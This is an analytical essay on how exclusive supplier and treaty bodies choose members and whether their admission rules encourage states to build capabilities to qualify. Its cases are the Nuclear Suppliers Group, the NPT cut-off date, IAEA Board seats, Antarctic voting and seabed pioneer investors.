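# Admission rules for exclusive technology clubs and their effect on nonproliferation

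## What supplier clubs are and how they choose members

A supplier regime is an informal group of exporting states that agree on common rules for selling sensitive technology. The four main regimes today cover nuclear goods, missiles, chemical and biological materials, and conventional arms, along with many dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. None of the four is based on a treaty. Members agree on guidelines and lists of goods to control, and each government writes these into its own law and decides on its own export licences. Existing members choose which states to admit. Their choice affects who follows the rules and who stays outside, and it may also affect who builds the technology. Governments that control advanced AI chips and AI models have faced a similar choice since 2025.

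### Why exporters coordinate

*The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) describes buyers who could "shop around" among exporters until one supplies a sensitive item. A country that refused has then lost the sale without keeping the item from the buyer, so each government has good reason to refuse only if it trusts the others to refuse as well.

The regimes deal with this by sharing refusals. When a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group denies a licence for a dual-use item, it notifies the others, and a second member that receives the same request consults the first before deciding. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has a similar "no-undercut" policy. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, is looser. Under its *Basic Documents* (2015), one member's denial does not oblige another to refuse, but a member that approves an essentially identical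 sale of a sensitive item within three years of the denial must tell the rest within 60 days.

A seller outside the group can undo much of this. In 1988, a year after the G7 countries founded the missile regime, China sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of 3,000 km, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Outside competition also helped to loosen the regime's rules on drones, though more slowly. Brockmann (2019), in *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*, notes that China and Israel, the main exporters of military drones besides the United States, were both outside the regime, and that American companies complained about the advantage this gave their competitors. In July 2020 the US government reinterpreted the regime's guidelines so that certain large drones flying below 800 km per hour faced weaker restrictions. It did so partly to increase sales, according to the Center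 for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020).

Chipmaking machines now raise the same problem. In *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue that the United States must win its partners' support to keep this equipment from China.

Ford (2022), a former US assistant secretary of state, argues in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* that Washington and Moscow cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons during the Cold War because neither wanted new nuclear-armed states. Ford thinks this shared interest survives for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but doubts that the missile and Wassenaar regimes suit an era of great-power rivalry. If so, the right membership differs from one technology to another, because a rival may be useful in a group whose aim it shares, but its veto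 is a serious liability in a group that exists partly to restrain it.

### The four regimes

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in London in 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. Its 48 members set conditions for nuclear exports. One condition is that recipients other than the recognised nuclear powers accept full-scope safeguards, which means international inspection of all their nuclear material, not only what they import. The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime focus on restricting exports of rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km.

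The Australia Group was formed in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, having bought some of the ingredients through ordinary trade. It coordinates controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons among 42 countries and the European Union, according to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*. The Wassenaar Arrangement started work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, and has grown from 33 members to 42, by a WTO publication's count. Memberships overlap heavily, and Brockmann counted 30 states that belonged to all four regimes in 2019, most of them Western and industrialised.

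### What members gain

The most obvious benefit of membership is easier trade, but the regimes do not promise it. The MTCR states that membership gives no entitlement to another member's technology, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group applies its conditions to both members and non-members. The advantage comes from national law. The United States, for instance, restricts transfers of missile technology to countries outside the missile regime, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Brockmann observes that India joined three regimes within four years and improved its status as an export destination over the same period, particularly with the United States. It is unclear how much membership contributed to this improvement.

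Members also receive notices of refused licences, intelligence on front companies, and warnings about new smuggling methods. The quality of this information varies. Governments often keep their most sensitive intelligence for close partners. A 2002 report by the US General Accounting Office, which Brockmann cites, found that many members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group failed to share even basic information. Reitmann adds that members have since shared less as relations between several of them have worsened.

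Participants can also veto new members and changes to the control lists. Brockmann mentions the prestige of belonging to the group of suppliers, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests that membership in the missile regime can help legitimise long-range missiles that a state already has, which may have influenced India's decision to join.

Membership also limits a state's freedom to export. Some suppliers deliberately stay out to avoid restrictions and criticism of their exports. Others become adherents, following a regime's rules without being members. Adherents to the nuclear guidelines acquire no rights or privileges. The practical gain from membership therefore depends on how much better off a state would be as a member than as an adherent, and a state with a large business in controlled goods may be worse off as a member.

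### Types of admission rule

A capability test is based on what a state can make, export or do. The Australia Group, for example, admits only states that manufacture, export or tranship the goods on its lists. A conduct test is based on how a state behaves. According to the MTCR's *Membership* page, members of the missile regime tend to consider whether a candidate has effective export controls in law and enforces them.

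A renunciation test requires a state to give up a capability before it may join, as Argentina gave up its Condor II ballistic missile before entering the missile regime in 1993. A cut-off date denies a status to states that acquire the relevant capability after that date. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so India's 1974 test did not earn it that status.

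The consensus rule requires that no member object, so each member can veto admissions and rule changes. India applied to the missile regime in June 2015. Italy blocked the application that October, and India entered only in June 2016, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*.

Most regimes mix these types, and all four decide by consensus. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, circulated the Nuclear Suppliers Group's criteria on the group's behalf in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The other three regimes publish their own.

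| Regime | What a candidate must be able to do | How it must behave | Force of the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Supply listed items, transit included | Follow the guidelines; have export controls in force; belong to the NPT or an equivalent treaty and comply with it; support nonproliferation efforts | Factors to consider |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | No published requirement | Show a lasting commitment to nonproliferation; enforce effective export controls | Factors to consider |
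| Australia Group | Make, export or tranship listed items | Belong in good standing to the biological and chemical weapons conventions; enforce controls with penalties; share information | All mandatory, no exceptions |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Produce or export arms or industrial equipment | Use the control lists; adhere to the main weapons treaties and other regimes' guidelines; have fully effective controls | Factors to consider |

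Supplier clubs require less technical capability than their name suggests. A state can meet two of the capability requirements by having a busy port. Most members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group lack a self-sufficient fuel cycle and are major importers of nuclear items. None of the published criteria requires a state to enrich uranium or own a long-range missile, so a government that wants only membership has easier ways to qualify than building the most dangerous technology on the control lists.

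The last column matters as much because, where criteria are only factors to consider, members can admit a country that doesn't meet one. Wassenaar's list includes adherence to the NPT, which India has never joined, yet India entered Wassenaar in December 2017. It had failed to win consensus in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in June 2016, as the trade journal WorldECR (2018) reported.

Meeting the criteria improves a candidate's chances but does not guarantee admission. Members may also have reasons that no criterion mentions. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) noted that some governments wanted India in the Nuclear Suppliers Group partly for reasons unrelated to nuclear trade controls. Vetoes can also be political. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* raises the option of majority or two-thirds votes on some decisions, because under consensus one state can hold up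 an admission. Nine other countries applied to the missile regime alongside India in 2015, and none of them was admitted that year.

### A simple model of the incentive

Suppose that a state outside a regime is deciding whether to build a capability. Let B be the gain from membership over staying outside, and p the chance that building brings admission. V is the capability's own value to the state, whether in security, income or pride, and K is the cost of building it. The state builds if

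pB + V > K.

In an example with invented numbers, B = 10, V = 3 and K = 6. If building does nothing for admission (p = 0), pB + V is 3, which is less than K, so the state does not build. If building brings an even chance of admission (p = 0.5), pB + V is 8 and the state builds. If export controls then raise K to 9, the state again does not build. The tipping point is p = (K − V)/B, which is 0.3 when K is 6 and 0.6 when K is 9.

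A capability test raises p if it counts the capability in question. The consensus rule lowers p because members may veto even a qualified candidate. Under a pure conduct test, building the capability does not help a state gain admission, so p = 0 and the decision depends on whether V exceeds K. A cut-off date also makes p = 0 for every state that misses it, although announcing the date in advance gives outsiders a reason to hurry.

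A renunciation test changes the decision for a state that already has the capability. The state has already spent K, so it compares V, the value of keeping the capability, with B, the value of guaranteed admission. It gives up the capability only if B exceeds V. If B is 10, a state that values its missiles at 3 would give them up, but one that values them at 12 would keep them.

Export controls are less reliable in this model than the worked example suggests, because they can raise B as well as K. Stricter controls put states outside the group at a greater disadvantage. If the controls that push K to 9 also push B to 14, then at p = 0.5 the left side becomes 7 + 3 = 10, and the state builds after all. Controls may also raise V, because a domestic supply is worth more when the foreign one may stop without warning. Cromer (2026), in *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability Is Testing the Limits...*,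 argues that India is guarding against dependence on American technology because Washington has moved away from export controls based on settled rules.

The model represents a government as a single calculating actor, which few governments are, and nobody can observe B or V directly. It is still useful for showing which term a given rule changes.

### Compliance, holdouts and building to qualify

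We can ask of any admission rule whether it improved compliance, which states it left out, and whether it gave states a reason to build the capability in order to qualify.

Good behaviour among members is weak evidence that admission rules improve compliance, because a conduct test admits states that already behave well. Neither the Nuclear Suppliers Group nor the missile regime verifies how its members apply the rules. Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has obliged every state to maintain export controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so a candidate might have passed a new export law even without the prospect of membership. Reitmann points out that some of the world's largest shipping hubs have become models of export control without belonging to any regime. The best evidence that admission rules work is a change that a state makes between applying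 and joining, that goes beyond its existing obligations, and that lasts after admission.

A holdout is a state with relevant capability that remains outside a regime, either by choice or because members refuse to admit it. The reason matters because an easier admission test will not attract a state that prefers its freedom to sell. That reason is not always clear. Brockmann cites China as a supplier that chose to stay out of the missile regime, but Dawn reported that China had sought membership since 2004 and failed to win consensus.

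Building to qualify means acquiring a capability partly because it brings admission or higher status. In the model, the prospect of membership changes a state's decision to build only when K lies between V and pB + V. A state with V above K would have built anyway, so a capable state's wish to join does not show that it built in order to join. Wassenaar's guide to assessing why states accumulate weapons lists strategic advantage, national prestige, domestic production and entry to the export market, but not admission to a control regime.

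Several kinds of evidence could show whether a state is building a capability for security, for profit or to qualify for membership. A state that builds for security should respond to threats, put the capability into military service, and carry on whatever the club decides. One that builds for profit should have customers or a plausible plan to find some. One that builds to qualify should start or speed up work after members announce a capability test, aim at whatever the test measures, and slow down once its membership is secure. Cabinet papers and budget requests that mention admission would be stronger evidence than speeches, since a government seeking entry has a strong incentive to describe its programme in the club's language. Comparing states also helps, especially those with similar enemies and markets but different prospects of admission.

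A state that develops a technology as a hedge against unreliable suppliers can look much like one that develops it to gain membership. A credible guarantee of supply without membership should reveal the difference, because it could satisfy a hedging state but not one that wanted to join. Prestige is the hardest motive to isolate, since membership also confers prestige. The most informative events are an offer of admission to a state that has not yet built the technology and a permanent refusal to one that has just begun. If the programme stops after either, the prospect of membership was probably a large part of the reason for it.

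## The NPT's 1967 cut-off date and bodies that seat states by capability

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and a country that explodes a bomb today cannot become the sixth unless the parties amend the treaty. The IAEA, by contrast, reserves seats on its governing Board for the members "most advanced" in atomic technology, so a state that overtakes its neighbours can in principle claim one. The Antarctic Treaty and the early rules for deep-seabed mining also set tests that new states can meet. Open tests like these should lead states to build more in order to qualify than the NPT's closed list does, and in Antarctica they probably did.

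### Setting the date

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "has manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. All other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states, which promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accept full-scope safeguards.

The first drafts of the NPT contained no cut-off date. In August 1965 the United States proposed to define a nuclear state as one with independent power to use nuclear weapons as of a date left blank. Its March 1966 revision changed the test to control of nuclear weapons but kept the blank. The Soviet draft of September 1965 referred to parties "possessing" nuclear weapons and offered no definition.

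*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), a history by a former Egyptian delegate to the talks, reports two British objections to the Soviet wording. The first was that, without a fixed date, a government could delay ratifying until it had built a bomb and then join as a nuclear power. The second was that "possessing" was too loose a word, since it might cover a country that merely had custody of an ally's weapons. The first objection describes building a bomb to qualify, so negotiators knew about the problem before they chose a date.

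The United States and the Soviet Union, which co-chaired the disarmament committee in Geneva, filled in the cut-off date in identical drafts on 24 August 1967. Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, notes that the definition went into the final treaty unchanged. The deadline had passed almost eight months before other governments read it, so none could rush a test to meet it. Any date between China's first explosion in October 1964 and the draft would have produced the same five states, so the two governments may have chosen New Year's Day for tidiness.

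Article IX's word "exploded" mattered as much as its date. An American analyst, D.G. Brennan, had argued in April 1967 that the best criterion was a government's decision to make a nuclear explosive, but outsiders can rarely observe such a decision, whereas they can usually detect a nuclear test. Israel might have had a case under Brennan's criterion, though not under Article IX, because it secretly acquired the ability to build a device at around this time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. Shaker points out that a state could in theory reveal a secret explosion from before 1967 and claim nuclear-weapon-state status late, but none has tried.

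### What the date changed

In the incentive model, the date reduced the chance that a new bomb would bring recognition under the treaty to zero. According to Shaker, a country that tested after 1967 and then asked to join would have to enter as a non-nuclear-weapon state, bound not to manufacture the weapons it was already making, or have the treaty amended. Timerbaev explains that an amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every party then sitting on the IAEA's Board, so any of these states can block the recognition of a sixth nuclear-weapon state.

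The treaty's negotiators settled on two categories of state, with none in between. Alva Myrdal, Sweden's representative in Geneva, had distinguished four: the superpowers, other states with some nuclear weapons, states with the potential to build them, and states with no such prospect. She doubted that one treaty could cover them all.

Under the cut-off, India, Israel and Pakistan could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would require them to disarm, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*. India called the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states discriminatory and stayed out, as Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias* recounts. The treaty therefore does not bind three of the countries it was most meant to restrain, and it offers them little unless they disarm completely.

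The cut-off also had no effect on the other reasons for wanting a bomb. India tested in 1974, and India and Pakistan both tested in 1998. In June 1998, the UN Security Council restated in Resolution 1172 that neither country could be a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. But a cut-off date controls only the benefits that governments agree to tie to it, and India later won an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trade rules.

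The date's effect on compliance among members is harder to judge. Several industrial states that could have built weapons, including West Germany, Italy and Japan, did not sign when the treaty opened in July 1968 and joined later. During the negotiations, West Germany and Italy had pressed for a time limit on the treaty, but they do not seem to have asked for a later cut-off. They wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, whatever status the treaty would give them. The compromise was a conference after 25 years, which extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. American and Soviet pressure, alliance guarantees and access to civilian nuclear technology probably did more than the cut-off date to bring such states into the treaty.

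South Africa took the only route into the NPT that the definition leaves open to a later nuclear-armed state, which is to disarm and join as a non-nuclear-weapon state. It built a small number of nuclear devices in the 1970s and 1980s without testing any, dismantled them, and joined in July 1991. President F.W. de Klerk disclosed the programme only in March 1993, so South Africa had not openly traded its weapons for admission. He said the country disarmed mainly because the threat had disappeared, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was independent and the Cold War was over. The government also wanted to end its isolation. South Africa shows that a nuclear-armed state will sometimes accept the treaty's terms, but it did so once the weapons had lost most of their value to it. India and Pakistan have seen no comparable change in their security.

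### India's 1998 tests and the test-ban deadline

The NPT's cut-off date had already passed, so it provides no evidence on whether an approaching deadline makes states hurry. The usual example of a state hurrying is India's decision to test in May 1998, which some analysts attribute partly to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996 and can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. The 44 are the countries that took part in the 1996 session of the Geneva negotiations and appeared on IAEA lists of states with power or research reactors.

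This capability test gave each state with a reactor a veto over the treaty's entry into force, but it also made that state a target for pressure. India, which was on the list, objected that other countries were making their treaty depend on a government that had already rejected it. India blocked the text in Geneva in August 1996, and Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it the following month.

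The deadline comes from Article XIV. If the treaty was not in force three years after it opened for signature, the states that had ratified it could meet to consider how to speed up ratification. India could therefore expect organised pressure to sign from September 1999, and a test after that date would do it more diplomatic harm. India's conduct fits this account reasonably well. It prepared to test in late 1995, while negotiators were working towards a 1996 ban, and held back after American satellites spotted the preparations and Washington protested. In May 1998 it exploded five devices over three days and immediately announced a moratorium on testing.

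This explanation has several problems. The treaty could not bind India unless India signed it, and could not enter into force unless India ratified it, so the deadline had political but no legal force. It was also still 16 months away in May 1998. The governments of H.D. Deve Gowda and I.K. Gujral, which held office between June 1996 and March 1998, faced the same deadline and did not test. Atal Bihari Vajpayee's government tested within two months of taking power. His party, the BJP, had promised in its manifesto to exercise the nuclear option, and the party's predecessor had called for an Indian bomb since the 1960s.

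India may also have tested for security reasons. After the tests, Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton and cited China, a nuclear-armed neighbour with which India had fought a war, and Chinese help for Pakistan's weapons programme. Pakistan had tested a medium-range missile that April. India's weapons scientists also wanted more tests because they had only one explosion, from 1974, on which to base newer designs. Vajpayee told parliament that being a nuclear-weapon state "is not a conferment that we seek". A government that had just failed to gain recognition would probably say this anyway, but no Indian leader could have expected the tests to reopen Article IX.

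The change of government explains the timing at least as well as the test ban does. The ban most plausibly made waiting look worse to leaders who already wanted to test.

France and China show the effect of a deadline more clearly. In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced a final series of tests that would end by May 1996, after which France would sign the ban. France carried out six tests. China tested for the last time on 29 July 1996 and declared a moratorium, and both countries signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature. Neither had any status to gain, but they hurried because they meant to accept the ban and wanted their test data first. This suggests that a deadline announced in advance most strongly affects states that plan to join.

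### Board seats for the "most advanced"

The IAEA's Board of Governors oversees the agency's inspections. Article VI of the 1957 statute reserved five seats for the countries "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and it counted mining raw materials, chiefly uranium, as part of that technology. The statute also divided the world into eight regions and gave a seat to the most advanced member in each region that those five did not represent. The outgoing Board picks the holders of these seats every year, and the General Conference of all members elects the rest of the Board.

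Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States took the first five seats. Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia and Japan qualified as regional leaders. An amendment that took effect in 1973 raised the worldwide group from five to nine, and West Germany and Italy joined the designated members.

India had helped to design the test that it passed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) finds that in the 1956 negotiations India was the first delegation to propose eight regions, and that the final formula stayed close to its list. One of the regions was South Asia, where India had no serious rival. Belgium, then a major uranium supplier, argued in the same talks that producers deserved representation "as a right". Both governments wanted rules that rewarded what they already had.

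Members never agreed on a way to measure advancement. Egypt suggested in 1956 that countries claiming superiority should have to prove it. In 1969 Belgium proposed counting installed nuclear power and fuel-cycle capability, and in 1982 Spain proposed ranking members by generating capacity, verified by the agency. Spain calculated that 20 states would qualify in 1983 and 23 by 1987. The Belgian and Spanish proposals would have made the designations easier to check, but they would also have given governments a number to aim at. Because "most advanced" is vague, no particular reactor guarantees a seat, which probably weakens the incentive to build.

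Direct evidence that any state built reactors or mines to win a seat on the Board is hard to find. India set up its atomic energy commission in 1948, nine years before the agency existed. South Africa announced its own uranium enrichment process in 1970, by which time it had held the African seat for more than a decade and had no close competitor.

Latin America is a better test, because Brazil and Argentina were close enough in capability that extra effort could have affected which one got the designated seat. Mayhew's lists show Brazil in that seat in 1957, Argentina in 1963 and Brazil again in 1973. In each of those years the other country sat on the Board as an elected member, so it lost rather little, and the alternation looks more like taking turns than a race. Both countries pursued ambitious nuclear programmes, but military rivalry, energy needs and prestige explain them without the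 incentive of a Board seat.

South Africa's removal from the IAEA Board of Governors shows how members treated a capability rule when they strongly objected to the state that satisfied it. IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), a General Conference resolution, asked the Board to reconsider South Africa's seat because of apartheid. IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-First Plenary Meeting* (1977) includes Zaire's argument that the seat gave apartheid "an air of respectability". South Africa replied, in IAEA's *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976), that the statute allowed the Board to consider only technology, uranium production and geography.

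In June 1977 the Board gave the African seat to Egypt. The IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1978) shows that South Africa's delegate protested that September that nobody had suggested another African country was more advanced. South Africa had a strong case under the text of the statute, but most members thought the country's conduct mattered more.

In the same speech, the delegate assured the conference that South Africa neither had nor intended to develop a nuclear explosive. South Africa was developing one at the time. The "most advanced" test, which took no account of conduct, had given a government with a secret weapons programme a seat on the body that supervises safeguards.

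Expulsion did not improve South Africa's behaviour either. In 1979 the General Conference went further and, on Nigeria's proposal, refused the South African delegation's credentials. The agency's head wrote to Pretoria in December 1984 and July 1985 offering to bring all of South Africa's nuclear facilities under safeguards but had received no reply, according to a 1985 IAEA report. South Africa returned to the Board in 1995, after it had disarmed and held democratic elections.

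By contrast, China joined the agency in 1984, and that June the Board agreed without discussion to propose an additional designated seat for it. China did not join the NPT until 1992. African and Asian members had been asking for more elected seats since 1977, pointing out that Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members but only 15% of the Board. An amendment to enlarge the Board passed in 1999 and, according to Mayhew, had still not taken effect in 2026.

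Relevant capability did not guarantee a region much weight on the Board. Niger, a uranium producer which then held an elected seat, complained in 1977 that it would be absurd if the regions that mined so much of the world's uranium could not make themselves heard. JTA's *Israel Protests Naming of Egyptian to Atomic Energy Organization* reported a different complaint from Israel, whose delegate protested that the agency had placed it in a region with Arab states and that it would therefore never have a governor who represented its interests.

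The class is formally open, but its membership has changed slowly. The United States observed in 1969 that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members". The sitting Board applies the test, so the states that benefit from the current ranking also decide whether a newcomer has overtaken them.

### Research stations and votes in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 offers much better evidence of states building capability to qualify for a seat. Twelve countries negotiated it and hold permanent voting rights as consultative parties. Under Article IX, a state that joins later may vote only while it shows its interest in the continent by "conducting substantial scientific research activity there", such as setting up a scientific station or sending an expedition. The existing voters decide by consensus whether an applicant has done enough.

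Eighteen more states have gained a vote, including East Germany, which no longer exists. The dates for nine of them show a close link between stations and status.

| State | Station opened | Voting status |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | February 1977 | July 1977 |
| West Germany | Early 1981 | March 1981 |
| Brazil | February 1984 | September 1983 |
| India | Early 1984 | September 1983 |
| Uruguay | December 1984 | October 1985 |
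| China | February 1985 | October 1985 |
| South Korea | February 1988 | October 1989 |
| Peru | February 1989 | October 1989 |
| Netherlands | None | November 1990 |

The most direct testimony comes from Guo Kun, who attended the 1983 consultative meeting in a Chinese delegation that had no vote. Guo recalled that the chair asked the delegation to leave the room for coffee when decisions came up. Guo vowed not to attend another such meeting until China had a station, and then led the team that built one. The station opened less than 18 months after the meeting, and China had its vote within another eight months. Guo told this story years later, and Chinese media have repeated it as a patriotic lesson, so it is weaker evidence than a cabinet paper from 1983 would be. But Guo did give the rule as the motive, and the dates are consistent with that.

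The evidence for most of the others is circumstantial. Six of the nine states in the table put their stations on King George Island, which is close to South America and one of the easiest places in Antarctica to supply. Neighbouring stations tend to duplicate each other's work, so a government interested only in science would have had reasons to build elsewhere. One that needed a station to show to the consultative parties would choose the cheapest site, though a country new to polar logistics might make the same choice for safety.

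The timing also fits the model. Fifteen states gained voting status between 1977 and 1990, when the parties were negotiating rules on fishing and then on mining. In 1991 they agreed to ban mining, and only three more states have qualified since. Under the model, membership became more valuable while members were dividing up possible resources and less valuable once they had stopped. By 1991, however, many of the countries that could afford a polar programme had already joined, which would have slowed admissions anyway.

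The consultative parties have not always required a country to build a research station to get a vote. India and Brazil received votes because of their expeditions, before their stations opened. India landed its first expedition in January 1982, joined the Antarctic Treaty in August 1983 and received its vote less than a month later. The Netherlands qualified with research it carried out from other countries' stations. These decisions reduced the incentive to build unnecessary stations.

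The parties later added a conduct test. Since the environmental protocol took effect in 1998, a new applicant must also have ratified it. Because admission requires consensus, existing voters can also block an applicant for political reasons. In 2024 they could not agree to admit either Canada or Belarus.

The Antarctic rule rewarded scientific research, which its drafters wanted to encourage. A state that built a station purely for the vote still produced some science, though it damaged a small part of the coast. The same incentive would be far more dangerous if it applied to uranium enrichment or long-range missiles.

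### Spending thresholds for seabed mining

The rules for seabed mining made investment a condition of qualification. In April 1982, the UN conference that wrote the Convention on the Law of the Sea also adopted Resolution II, which protected companies and governments that had already invested in collecting metal-rich nodules from the ocean floor. A "pioneer investor" could register an area of up to 150,000 square kilometres, explore it without competition, and have priority once the new seabed authority allowed production.

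The resolution named France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union, along with four multinational consortia. Each had to have spent at least $30 million, in 1982 dollars, before 1 January 1983, with at least a tenth of it on finding and surveying the area in question. Developing countries had until 1 January 1985. In every case the state concerned had to sign the convention.

Unlike the NPT's cut-off, these dates were in the future when governments adopted them. The named states had eight months to make up any shortfall, and developing countries had 32 months. A spending test is also unusually easy to meet on purpose, because the money counts whether or not it produces anything useful.

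India is the case that most suggests a state building a programme to qualify. Its researchers recovered their first nodules only in January 1981, and the government created a department for ocean development that July, while the conference was still negotiating. India became the first registered pioneer investor in August 1987, and France, Japan and the Soviet Union followed in December. The speed of India's programme is consistent with building to qualify, but equally consistent with wanting nickel, copper and cobalt, which India largely imported. India's bargaining at the conference also did much to secure its place in the text. References to the threshold in budget papers from 1981 and 1982 would help settle whether India built its programme to qualify.

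The commission that prepared the new authority relaxed the rules in 1986, which gave later entrants more time. China registered in 1991, as did a group of mostly Eastern European states. South Korea registered in August 1994, three months before the convention entered into force and the opportunity ended. Korea's timing is better evidence of a deadline effect than India's, but it shows only when Korea applied and is little evidence of why it had begun exploring.

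The four consortia, which included some of the most experienced companies in the field, never registered. The United States, Britain and West Germany had refused to sign the convention because they objected to its mining rules, and Washington had passed its own law in 1980 to license American firms. The signature requirement worked as a conduct test, and it kept out much of the capability that the spending test was meant to recognise.

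By the time the convention took effect in November 1994, none of the registered investors had begun commercial mining. That year governments agreed that four seats on the seabed authority's 36-member council would go to countries chosen from the eight largest investors in seabed activities. The rule has no fixed investment threshold or closing date, so a country that wants one of these seats has to invest enough to rank among the top eight.

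## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the cases of India and Pakistan

The NPT's cut-off date denied India recognition as a nuclear-weapon state but could not stop it from making a bomb with imported equipment. After India's 1974 test, the main exporters began to agree on what they would sell and on what terms. They gradually tied their trade to the treaty, then made an exception for India in 2008. They have since failed to agree on whether India or Pakistan should join them in writing the rules.

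### From seven suppliers to 48

India's device depended on American heavy water as well as the Canadian reactor. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany met in London to prevent a repeat.

Before the Nuclear Suppliers Group was founded, a committee of nuclear exporters had been working since 1971 on a list of goods that NPT parties should sell only under safeguards. This was the Zangger Committee, named after its Swiss chairman. According to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), it applies a strict treaty test, and all 39 members are NPT parties that can supply items on the list. In 1975 this test excluded France, a major exporter that had not joined the treaty. The NPT also did not control sales of technology, such as reactor designs, or oblige its parties to restrict exports for enrichment and reprocessing. *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers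 Group Policy* (Hibbs, 2016) identifies these gaps as the founders' reasons for wanting a separate group.

The founders were therefore willing to include suppliers outside the NPT. Some also thought this would show developing countries that the group was not a cartel, while others warned that it would change the group's character. The same disagreement arose again 40 years later over India.

The group had fifteen members by January 1978, when it published its first guidelines. It did not meet again until 1991, though more countries signed up to the guidelines in the meantime. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, draws on newly released archives to argue that the group was incomplete until the 1990s, and attributes the delay to France.

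The superpowers mostly kept their rivalry out of this early group, and *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2017) describes an understanding between them to do so. They still thought about membership strategically. In March 1977, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, warned President Carter that a larger group would let the Soviet Union see into Western suppliers' dealings with Western customers.

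The group had 27 members at the end of 1991 and 48 in April 2013, when Serbia became the latest country to join. The newcomers included Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and China. The number of potential suppliers has grown faster than the membership. Fewer than a dozen countries could make the controlled goods in the 1970s, but in 2011 one member estimated that 110 could supply the dual-use items then on the lists, and more than half were outside the group.

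### The five membership factors

The group first published its membership factors in 1997. The current version, which the IAEA circulated in May 2026, lists them as points that members should consider "among others", so the list is neither compulsory nor complete.

The capability factor, the ability to supply listed items, has not prevented Malta or Iceland from joining, though neither has a nuclear power plant. India builds its own power reactors and Pakistan enriches uranium, so both satisfy this factor.

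A candidate should also adhere to the guidelines and act in accordance with them. It can adhere before it applies by sending a letter to the head of the IAEA. Members will count this in its favour, but nobody in the group checks whether adherents follow the guidelines. India sent such a letter on 9 May 2016 and Pakistan on 18 May.

The next factor is whether a candidate has domestic export controls with legal force. Members usually hold talks with the candidate and evaluate its controls before deciding whether to admit it. Hibbs reports that after such talks some candidates took steps that were in effect conditions of entry. Members probably have the most influence over an applicant's behaviour at this stage.

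The treaty factor is the main obstacle for India and Pakistan. A candidate should belong to the NPT, to one of five regional treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones, or to an equivalent agreement. It should comply fully with that agreement and, "as appropriate", accept full-scope safeguards. India and Pakistan do neither, and cannot without giving up their nuclear weapons.

Finally, a candidate should support international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery vehicles. This criterion is vague enough to cover almost any grievance about a candidate's past. Pakistan's main problem under it is Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in its enrichment programme, whose smuggling network sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea before it was exposed in 2003 and 2004.

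According to Hibbs, most members have met most or all of the five factors. Any member that considers a factor essential can also block an applicant that doesn't meet it, even if the other 47 are willing to admit the applicant.

### The 1992 safeguards condition

Under the original guidelines, a buyer had to accept inspections of the equipment it imported and the nuclear material processed in it. It could still run an imported reactor under safeguards while making weapons material in an uninspected plant. Members had discussed a stricter rule since 1977, but did not adopt it until their Warsaw meeting in 1992, the year France joined the NPT. From then on, non-nuclear-weapon states had to accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear material, before they could buy reactors, fuel or other specifically nuclear items.

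For India, Israel and Pakistan, the condition worked as a renunciation test on trade, because accepting it would have ended their weapons programmes.

The admissions of Argentina and Brazil show that, within the treaty factor, members have cared most about full-scope safeguards. Argentina joined the group in April 1994, ten months before it acceded to the NPT, and Brazil joined in April 1996, more than two years before it acceded. The group admitted both only after they had accepted, through a joint agreement with the IAEA, the full-scope safeguards that the NPT would have required. The 1992 rule probably did not cause either country's change of policy, because both had agreed to those safeguards in 1991.

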